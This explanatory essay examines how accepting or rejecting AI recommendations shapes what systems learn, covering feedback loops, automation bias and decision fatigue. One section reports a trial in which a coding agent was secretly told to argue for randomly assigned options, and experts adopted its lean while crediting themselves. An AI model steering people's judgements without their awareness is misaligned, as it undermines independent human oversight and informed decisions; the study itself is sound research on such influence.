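# How accepting or rejecting machine recommendations changes what the system learns and recommends

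## What a system learns when someone accepts its recommendation

A recommender, in the broad sense, is any system that proposes an option that a person can accept, reject or ignore. Familiar examples include online shops and video feeds. Others are a diagnostic aid that suggests a finding, a code editor that offers to finish a line, a chatbot with a thumbs-up button under each reply, and a software agent that asks before it deletes a file. Many such systems record the person's response, such as a click, an approval, an override or a thumbs-up. This recorded response is the acceptance signal, and the acceptance rate is the share of recommendations shown that people accept. Developers like these signals because people produce them by using the product, so they take almost no extra effort to collect.

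Some recommenders then learn from the signals, which creates a feedback loop in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) describe this loop for shops and streaming services, where people's choices determine the data that train the recommender and the recommender's outputs influence people's next choices. How much this matters depends on why people accept. The system would be learning from people's judgement if they accepted only what they had already judged to be right, but they also accept out of trust, habit or tiredness, and then part of what the system learns is the effect of its own influence.

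### Once round the loop

Suppose a hospital tool marks each medical scan normal or abnormal, and a clinician accepts or overrides the mark. If the clinician accepts a "normal" mark, the hospital's software stores the scan with that label. Some months later, the company behind the tool trains a new version on the stored scans and labels, which pushes that version towards calling similar scans normal. Clinicians then accept or override the new version's marks.

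Nobody in this cycle found out whether the patient was ill. The patient's actual condition is the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, whether or not anyone has recorded it. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) analyse a company in this position. Establishing the true diagnosis costs too much, so the company trains its model on whatever the doctors decided, right or wrong, and grades it by how well it matches their decisions. A model could score perfectly while reproducing every mistake the doctors made, and unless the company measures the ground truth, it cannot tell whether successive versions are getting better or worse.

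A breast-screening model in Moscow is fairly similar to the scan tool. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev et al., 2025) followed the model across 112 medical facilities. The model read each exam first, then a radiologist read it and could click a button to agree or disagree with the AI. The answers went to the developer, who released several new versions over the period. They served as a preliminary measure of agreement, while the scan tool makes greater use of such responses.

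### What an acceptance can mean

When the clinician accepted the mark "normal", the system stored the label "normal" regardless of the reason. The clinician may have read the scan first and reached the same view, or may have been leaning towards "abnormal" and changed course after seeing the mark. Accept may have been the default button or the quickest way to the next scan, or the clinician may not have looked at the image at all. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, against other available evidence, explains some acceptances of this kind.

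*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes three imagined clinicians who all receive the same advice, to start a heart-failure patient on a drug that the guidelines recommend. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the guideline but has never started anyone on the drug alone, so he overrides the recommendation and refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts out of habit, as she does with 95% of recommendations. A system that counts clicks records two acceptances and one rejection, but only the experienced doctor's click contains much information about whether the drug suits the patient. Singh and colleagues work for a company that deploys this kind of software and have not yet published tests of their framework, though the example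 doesn't depend on such tests.

Acceptance rates differ a lot between people. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists used the same tool to draft reports and accepted about 68%, 66% and 41% of its suggestions. The rates alone don't show whether the third radiologist was more careful or just pickier about wording.

Accepted recommendations can be mostly correct. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 images of the ear, first alone and then, three months later, with an AI's answer shown. In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. In 395 of those, the second diagnosis matched the AI's, which Yi and colleagues count as an acceptance, and 95.9% of these final diagnoses were correct.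 The AI was right on 95% of the images. But a clinician who accepts every answer without looking produces labels exactly as accurate as the AI's. Used as training data, those labels add no new information and mark each of the AI's errors as correct.

### Rejections and silence

Overrides can be unreliable feedback, even though overriding takes effort. Yi and colleagues found that the final diagnosis was correct in only 31.7% of the 104 readings where clinicians kept their own diagnosis over the AI's. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, from Singapore, similarly reports that when reader and AI disagreed, the AI was right in about 55% of cases for consultants and 67% for junior residents. The ear study probably overstates the AI's advantage somewhat, because its reference answers came from two specialists and the researchers dropped every image on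 which those two disagreed. Those are the cases where an override would be easiest to defend.

People also override for reasons that have nothing to do with whether the advice is right. Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types:

- **Context:** the clinician knows something the system does not, for instance that the patient has stopped taking a medicine.
- **Judgement:** the clinician has the same information and disagrees.
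- **Workflow:** the clinician agrees but has no time to act today.
- **Protocol:** a clinic rule requires something else first.
- **Capability:** the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice.

Only a judgement override means that the clinician disagrees with the recommendation itself. If 35 of 50 doctors override a recommendation for an effective drug because they are unsure how to start it, a system that treats overrides as disagreement will stop recommending the drug. The scheme's weakness is that the software has to infer the type of override from patterns of behaviour, because clinicians do not label their overrides.

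A log that records only acceptance or rejection also loses information about partial reliance, because it has to count it as one or the other. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of clinicians treating sepsis with AI advice, found that some of them "negotiated" with a recommendation, relying on it only in part.

In practice, most recommendations can go unanswered. The Moscow model processed 593,261 studies during monitoring, but Vasilev and colleagues collected only 8,406 clicks, roughly one for every 70 studies, from 33 radiologists who took part voluntarily. The 79.2% agreement they report therefore covers only radiologists who chose to click, and we don't know whether annoyed radiologists click more often than satisfied ones. A missing response is even harder to interpret on a shopping site. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that a person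 who never touched an item may never have seen it. Someone has to decide how the software records a missing answer. If the scan tool counted every unanswered mark as an acceptance, it would record perfect agreement on a day when nobody looked at the screen.

### A correct answer, a preference or a permission

A developer who trains on acceptances also has to decide what they are evidence of. When a clinician accepts a recommendation to label a scan as normal, the click might mean that the label is correct, that the clinician prefers it to the other options, or that the clinician is giving permission to act on it by filing the scan as normal and sending the patient home. One click can mean all three at once, which makes them easy to confuse.

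Of these, only a correct answer can be checked directly against ground truth. For the scan tool, that means doing a biopsy or waiting to see whether disease appears. This is slow and expensive, so developers do it sparingly. Vasilev and colleagues measured the Moscow model's diagnostic accuracy on 100 studies, with tissue analysis confirming the malignant cases and two experts agreeing on the benign ones. But for the hundreds of thousands of studies in routine use, the radiologist's conclusion, formed after the AI's reading, served as the ground truth.

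Preferences have no such external check, so researchers can only compare one expression of preference with another, such as a click with what the person felt afterwards. The two can differ, as when a headline attracts someone who then dislikes the article. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (2020) cites research on news sites in which more than half of clicks did not reflect what readers actually preferred.

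A logged acceptance is good evidence that the person gave permission. In Singh and colleagues' formal model, accepting a recommendation means carrying out the recommended action. Whether the action helped is a separate fact, learned later from a blood-pressure reading at 30 days or a hospital admission within 90. People often approve things they have doubts about. A clinician may agree to an extra scan because it can do no harm, and a user who lets a software agent delete a file has shown that the agent was allowed to delete it, but not that doing so was wise.

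Researchers also distinguish explicit signals, which people give on purpose to express a view (a star rating, a thumbs-up), from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour such as clicking, watching or buying. Implicit signals are far more plentiful but much noisier, since a click can be an accident and a purchase can be a gift. The two kinds can also overlap. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin and found that many used "implicit" behaviour to send a deliberate message. Some skip videos they enjoy, hoping to make a repetitive feed more varied. The system may interpret the skip as dislike when the person meant something closer to "enough for now". Conversely, the scan tool's accept button looks explicit, but if clinicians must click it to reach the next scan, it works more like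 an implicit signal.

### When there is no learning loop

A user's response to a recommendation affects the system only if someone trains it on such responses. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes three ways of updating a deployed model. In conventional updating, the developer changes the model occasionally, when users or an audit flag a problem. Dynamic updating adds constant monitoring but still changes the model in separate steps. Continuous updating routinely trains the model on new data from everyday use.

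Many systems do none of these on their own. A "locked" medical system gives the same result whenever it receives the same input, according to the US Food and Drug Administration definition used by Sparrow et al. in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified*. Medical AI on the market is generally locked, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), which counts more than 1,500 devices with US clearance or authorization by June 2026. Changing one of these devices requires controlled validation and regulatory assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the paperwork and cost of a new assessment in Europe often lead manufacturers to sell a static model.

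If nobody trains the scan tool on clinicians' answers, it has no learning loop, however much clinicians defer to it. Deference can still hurt patients, since a wrong mark that a clinician accepts is a wrong diagnosis, but the error doesn't carry over into the next version. Even a locked product can have a slow learning loop, because the company can collect clinicians' answers for a year, train a replacement on them and have the replacement authorized.

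### Where a loop acts

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and sorts the feedback loops in them by the part of the process that the output changes. The classification was designed for decisions about people, such as loans and college places, so applying it to the scan tool means treating the clinician's recorded diagnosis as the outcome.

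| Loop | What the system's output changes | How it could happen with the scan tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who or what reaches the system | Clinics where the tool performs badly stop using it, and their patients' scans vanish from the data |
| ML model | Which cases get a recorded answer | The hospital biopsies only patients with an "abnormal" mark and never learns the truth about the others |
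| Outcome | The answer, before anyone records it | A clinician who would have written "abnormal" sees the mark and writes "normal" |
| Feature | The inputs to later recommendations | Last year's mark sits in the patient's file, and the tool uses the file |
| Individual | The people themselves | After months with the tool, clinicians read scans differently |

Several of these feedback loops can run at once, and they don't always make things worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends a single item to 1,000 users from two groups, one more interested in the item than the other. In the sampling version, users who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In the feature version, the system at first underestimated one group's interest, but the loop corrected the mistake because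 each round supplied new, accurate data on what those users clicked. The simulation is simple, and the departures and accurate clicks were built into its rules, but it shows that a feedback loop can remove an error as well as entrench one.

A system can learn the wrong lesson from accurate records when its recommendations affect the outcomes it later learns from. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, point out that clinicians who change their decisions because of an imperfect model also change the outcomes in its future data. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* explains that successful tools change their future data too. Suppose a tool warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, the staff treat the patient, and the patient stays well. The record then shows a warning with no deterioration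 after it. A model that learns from enough such records may stop associating the warning signs with deterioration.

The loop through people is the hardest to find in the data. Herder and Atzenbeck, in *Feedback loops and mutual reinforcement in personalized interaction*, observe that users also learn about a system and adapt their expectations to its behaviour, and that their activities and decisions may change over time too. A clinician who has watched the scan tool get several hundred scans right has some reason to look less closely at the next one. The acceptance that follows looks the same in the log as those from the first week, when the clinician was still checking every scan.

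## Why people accept wrong recommendations

A clinician who has stopped checking every scan closely will eventually accept an incorrect mark from the machine. Psychologists studied this mistake in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and later researchers found it in hospitals, data entry and statistical analysis. The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. People sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject a machine that is more accurate than they are.

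### Commission and omission

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. A clinician commits an error of commission by following wrong advice, for instance by ordering a biopsy because the tool marked a clear scan "abnormal". An error of omission means missing something because the machine did not flag it. For example, a radiologist may miss a tumour because software that circles suspicious spots did not circle it. The log records an error of commission as an acceptance, but it may not record an error of omission at all, since the software made no recommendation to accept or reject.

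The founding experiment is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Some of the students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

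Professional pilots behaved much like students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments looked normal. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, and many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared.

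In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies, many of them medical, in *Automation bias*. They pooled the few with comparable figures and found that wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, compared with having no aid. This effect was much smaller than the one in the flight task.

### Effort, trust, responsibility and anchoring

The simplest explanation is that accepting a recommendation without checking it saves time and effort. If a tool is right on 95 scans in 100, 95 of every 100 checks change nothing, so someone who checks less may be making a sensible bet. But the five errors look much like the 95 correct results until somebody checks them.

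People who trust a tool may also see contrary evidence but discount it. In a follow-up flight experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick traced errors of omission to lapses in vigilance. They traced errors of commission partly to people failing to take in the other information and partly to people believing that the aid had better judgement. Early impressions may matter too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors.

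Another proposed cause is diffused responsibility, in which people ease off because they treat the machine as a colleague who is also keeping watch. Skitka and colleagues found some support for this: participants who had to answer for their performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds. But accountability could reduce errors simply by making people try harder. The same group found in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) that two-person crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong directives as often as people working alone, roughly as one would expect if each crew member was relying on the other.

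Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees, whether or not it comes from a machine. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African. The median guess was 25 after the low number and 45 after the high one. Experts anchor too. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which researchers manipulated the listing prices they showed estate agents. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet they anchored on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The undergraduates admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

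These explanations imply different results. If trust is the main cause, a wrong answer should mislead people less when they think it came from a poor source. If anchoring is the main cause, the source shouldn't matter. If people accept answers mainly to save effort, they should accept more wrong ones when rejecting them takes more work. Most experiments can't separate these causes, because the machine's answer comes first, saves work and has a good reputation all at once.

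### Clinicians given wrong advice

Thomas Dratsch, Xue Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The ten ratings in a warm-up set were all correct, but 12 of the 40 in the main set were deliberately wrong. When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right on 19.8% of images, the moderately experienced on 24.8% and the very experienced on 45.5%. Accuracy fell least among the very experienced, but still by nearly half. These figures don't show how the same radiologists would have done on the same images without a suggestion.

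Another mammography study found more harm among more skilled readers. According to The Transmitter, 50 professional readers interpreted cases with and without computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. One possible explanation is an error of omission. The software is most likely to leave difficult cancers unmarked, and the absence of a mark may have reassured readers who would otherwise have kept looking. Six readers are too few to show how common this is.

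Chatbots give advice in fluent prose, with reasons attached, which might make errors harder to spot. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional resources. One group saw the original recommendations, while the other saw versions with errors the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

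Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning at an average of 84.9% in the group given only sound advice and 73.3% in the group given some flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This gap is averaged over all the cases, including three in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases that contained them. The trial was small, but flawed advice lowered scores even though the physicians had recent training in AI and were free to ignore the chatbot.

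### When rejecting takes more work

Much of the data that trains AI systems comes from people who check labels suggested by another AI. Beck and colleagues studied this work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. (Scope 3 covers a company's indirect greenhouse gas emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers wrote the claims themselves, without any AI, so that they could control which ones were wrong. Experts had already established the correct figures.

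The experiment varied three things at random. Half the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to click "incorrect". The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. Half the workers could win a bonus of £0.75 for finishing among the most accurate 10%. Beck and colleagues then measured performance on the last seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with correct ones.

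When workers had to type in a correction, they rejected fewer figures overall. This lowered both the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that people reject) and the false override rate (the share of correct recommendations that people reject). Accuracy was slightly higher when a correction was required, at 68% against 66%, but it was unchanged in a statistical model that allowed for differences between workers.

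A little extra effort made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was right. Beck and colleagues call this a "weak tendency", but it came from adding a single box to the screen. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would miss it, and in an ordinary log it would look like a modest improvement in the AI's suggestions.

The other two changes had no clear effect. Workers who saw three wrong figures at the start were not noticeably more suspicious of the next seven, which counts against the idea that people quickly form a lasting view of a system. The bonus didn't improve accuracy either, but it was a weak incentive, at £0.75 for one worker in ten.

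Workers' existing attitudes to AI mattered more. About a week before the task, 1,230 people in the final sample had answered a survey on these attitudes. Those with more negative views of AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy. Still, the same AI would receive different acceptance signals depending on who reviewed its output.

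The kind of error made an even larger difference. Workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. One table contained a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly. Workers therefore probably accepted some wrong figures mainly because they did not know enough to object, rather than out of deference. The experiment can't show how many, because no group read the tables without a suggestion.

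### When people trust the machine too little

People also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran experiments in which participants could stake their earnings on forecasts from a statistical model or a person. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. Participants seemed to forgive a person's errors more easily than a machine's.

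This seems to conflict with the evidence on automation bias, and researchers have not fully reconciled the two. Beck and colleagues report that task difficulty and people's knowledge of AI both influence which tendency is stronger. Whether people notice the errors probably matters as well. Dietvorst's participants got feedback showing where the model had gone wrong, but a clinician who accepts a false "normal" mark may not learn of the mistake for months, so it doesn't damage the tool's reputation in the meantime.

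Relying too little on machine recommendations can also lead to errors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases. The median score was 76% for physicians who could use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 74% for those with conventional resources only. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points above the second group. Physicians may have gained so little from GPT-4 partly because they prompted it poorly, since the researchers wrote the prompts for its solo run with care. The ear study described earlier also suggests that clinicians can rely too little on AI, as those who kept their own diagnosis over the AI's were usually wrong.

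Some arithmetic shows how good a reviewer has to be before overriding helps. Suppose the scan tool is wrong on 5 scans in 100. A clinician who accepts every mark makes 5 errors. One who checks carefully catches 3 of the 5 wrong marks, but also overturns 4 of the 95 correct ones, and so makes 6 errors. In general, if a share *e* of the marks is wrong, overriding reduces errors only when

*e* × catch rate > (1 − *e*) × false override rate.

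With *e* at 5% and a catch rate of 60%, the false override rate has to stay below about 3.2%. This is harder with a more accurate tool, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. The 3.2% limit assumes that there are only two possible marks and that all errors are equally bad. Where a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, a clinician may be right to override negative results more often than positive ones. Still, a person who often defers to a good tool can be right to do so, even when the tool turns out to be wrong.

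### Why measuring overreliance requires ground truth

Overreliance usually means accepting recommendations that are wrong, and underreliance means rejecting ones that are right. Nobody can count either without knowing which recommendations were right, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't measure them. Suppose two hospitals each process 1,000 scans with a tool that makes one recommendation per scan, and clinicians in both accept 95% of the recommendations. In the first hospital, the tool is right on 950 scans and the clinicians reject exactly the 50 wrong recommendations. In the second, the tool is right on only 800 and the clinicians reject 50 recommendations more or less at random, so they catch about 10 of the 200 errors and accept the other 190.

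Researchers avoid this problem by planting errors in cases where they know the correct answer, as in the mammography, chatbot and emissions experiments. The method also works for tasks that involve some judgement. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had education experts review student work with deliberately inaccurate scores. The researchers made some scores too harsh and others too lenient, and labelled each as coming from either an AI or a person.

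Experiments that plant errors usually plant too many to be realistic. Wrong recommendations made up 30% of the main set in the mammography study, half the cases in the chatbot trial and four of the last seven tables in the emissions task. People who meet errors this often may become more watchful than they would be at work, where a good tool may go weeks without one. If so, the experiments understate how much people defer. The next section covers how long runs of mostly correct recommendations affect attention.

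Many decisions have no single correct answer, so researchers cannot plant an error and see whether people accept it. Competent people disagree, for example, about what to measure in an analysis or which business risk to accept. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the usual definition of overreliance cannot apply to these choices. They instead measured influence by randomly changing what the machine recommended and checking whether people's choices changed with it.

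### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, which reports a trial that Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran at the company. The paper presents the trial as a test of the common assumption that experts who hand their work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data about a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms and then recommend whether to expand or end it.

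The task contained five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in level | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to cover | The full membership | Only the enrolled farms |
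| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Roll the programme out | Discontinue it |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The participants did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its assigned option, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

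On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so participants who ignored it would have matched it 50% of the time, whatever their own views. For example, even if 90% of participants would have measured yield per hectare anyway, the agent would have favoured that option for only about half of them. Herdagdelen and colleagues also report that participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of these decisions, and the participants' own views determined the rest.

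Afterwards, the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, but their explanations left out much of how they had reached them. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, nobody suspected that the agent's position had been assigned, and those who followed it every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. This resembles the estate agents' denial that the listing price had influenced them, but Herdagdelen and colleagues asked people to justify their choices, and a justification can be good without naming the source of its arguments.

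The agent's lean had a much weaker effect on the last decision, whether to expand or end the programme. It raised the chance of a matching recommendation by 17 percentage points, but a gap at least that large would turn up about 7% of the time if the lean had no effect (p = 0.069), which misses the usual 5% threshold. With only 50 people, the result is compatible with no effect and also with one about twice as large. The effect was probably weaker because the analysts already had an estimate by then, which left less room for influence than an open question about method. The trial also tested whether the lean led people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. That effect was 23 points, also not statistically significant.

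The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier decisions. In an analysis that Herdagdelen and colleagues label exploratory, the sides assigned to the agent on those decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst who accepts the agent's choice of measure, comparison, farms and weights has accepted most of what determines the estimate, and the recommendation tends to follow from it. The 82% is a rough figure because the four random assignments had 16 possible combinations, with only about three participants for each.

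KIberblick notes that the researchers in this trial registered their analysis after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register an analysis in advance so that they can't pick whichever method gives the most striking result. The late registration hardly threatens the main finding, because no reasonable choice of method would produce a 72-point gap if the coin flip had no influence. It would be a more serious worry if the claim rested on one of the borderline results.

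A harder objection is that nobody in the trial made a mistake, because both options were defensible every time. An analyst with no strong view who takes a competent assistant's suggestion saves some time without losing accuracy. Much of the evidence fits this reading. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. On 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position, and Herdagdelen and colleagues suspect that many participants had no opinion at that point. On 39% of the decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

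This explanation fits less well with the participants who did have an opinion. When the agent disagreed with them, 60% switched sides, and the agent's lean raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether these participants were persuaded or simply went along. Good arguments may have persuaded them, but arguments were equally available for both sides. An analyst whom the agent talked out of using yield per hectare could have heard a good case for keeping it if the coin flip had gone the other way. The agent seldom explained why a competent person might choose the other option.

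The objection also doesn't settle what an expert's approval is worth. An organisation that asks an analyst to sign a recommendation usually wants a second, independent judgement. Here, the signature mostly confirmed the agent's position. Turner notes that an analysis can look sound, with correct code and calculations, and still depend on choices its author barely considered. A reviewer looking for errors in such an analysis would find none. A developer who treated these acceptances as expert preferences and trained the agent on them would be training it largely on random choices.

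The trial is a limited guide to ordinary work because it used one task, synthetic data, and an agent instructed to take sides. But KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent on the task with no assigned positions, it still chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Because of the coin flips in the trial, the agent pushed different analysts in different directions, and its influence largely cancelled out across the group. Without the coin flips, it would push nearly all of them the same way.

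## How repeated decisions change what people accept

A clinician might accept 90% of a scan tool's marks in the first hour of a shift and 97% in the last. The log records the change but not the reason. The clinician may be tired, may have stopped noticing the marks, or may have learned that the tool is rarely wrong. Or the later scans may have been easier. A company that trains on these answers would want to know the reason, because the clinician checked the late scans as carefully as the early ones only if the late scans were easier.

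### Four explanations

Decision fatigue is the proposed decline in decision quality after a person makes many decisions in a row. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a drift towards less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up. On this account, the clinician accepts more marks late in the shift because the earlier scans took hard thinking, and a rest should help.

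Habituation is a weakening response to a prompt that keeps appearing and seldom matters. It can develop even when the decisions take little thought. Someone who clicks through 50 trivial prompts may stop reading them without being tired, but may still read the next one if it looks different.

Checking less can also be a reasonable adjustment to rare errors. Take someone who starts with no idea how often a tool is wrong and treats every error rate as equally likely. After *n* correct answers in a row, that person should put the chance that the next one is wrong at 1/(*n* + 2), which is 10% after 8 correct answers and 1% after 98. Whether checking is still worthwhile depends on the stakes. It is worthwhile when

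chance of an error × share of errors that checking catches × cost of an error > cost of checking.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a software agent's commands is harmful, and reading a command takes ten seconds and always reveals the harm. If a harmful command would destroy an hour's work, reading saves an average of 3.6 seconds per command, so it isn't worth the ten seconds. If it would destroy a 40-hour week of work, reading saves an average of 144 seconds, so it is worth doing. This calculation depends on the error rate, which people often learn only by checking, so someone who has stopped checking may not notice when errors become more common.

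The fourth explanation is that the mix of cases changes. If the hospital sends urgent scans in the morning and routine check-ups in the afternoon, the tool may be right more often later in the day. The clinician would then accept more of its recommendations while being just as careful.

| Explanation | What should restore the earlier response | Data that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision fatigue | A rest | Tired and fresh people respond differently to cases from the same pool |
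| Habituation | A prompt that looks or works differently | The response weakens with each similar prompt, even when the decisions are easy |
| Reasonable adjustment | News that errors have become more common or more costly | People check less only where errors are rare or cheap |
| Changing mix of cases | The earlier mix of cases | The change disappears when cases arrive in random order |

Several of these causes can act at the same time. Researchers could start to separate them by planting known errors at random points in a session. If only the mix of cases has changed, people should catch planted errors as often late in the session as early on. If they catch fewer late in the session, the researchers could give some people a rest, show others a redesigned prompt and warn a third group about errors, then compare the catch rates.

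### The parole rulings

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and two food breaks split the day into three sessions. Judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end. The figure returned to about 65% after each break.

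Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had tired the judges, so they fell back on the default of refusing. Refusing did seem easier. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and had written verdicts nearly twice as long. The number of cases a judge had heard also predicted rulings better than elapsed time did, although the two were closely related. But the researchers didn't measure the judges' mental state. They also couldn't separate the effects of resting and eating, because the judges ate during every break.

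Fatigue explains the pattern only if prisoners who appeared late in a session had cases as strong as those who appeared early. Danziger and colleagues argued that the cases were equally strong, because the order depended mostly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived and the judge learned the details only when the prisoner appeared. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that the order was not random. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) recounts their argument that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation, but they did not report whether it was as steep.

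Glöckner also showed that the pattern could arise without tiredness. He simulated a judge who makes no errors and hears cases in random order, 36% of which merit a favourable ruling. If the next case looks too long to finish within the session's rough time limit, the judge takes the break first and hears that case afterwards. Because favourable rulings take longer, the judge postpones more of them. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones, so only about 13% of the cases that fit would be favourable. The simulated share of favourable rulings fell steeply within each session and jumped after the break, much like the real share.

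This explanation requires judges to guess how long the next case will take. Glöckner suggests that visible cues, such as the amount of material in the file, would be enough. When he removed the guessing, the decline disappeared. It returned when he both let each ruling slightly resemble the previous one and, as the original team had done in its analysis, dropped the last 5% of cases in each session.

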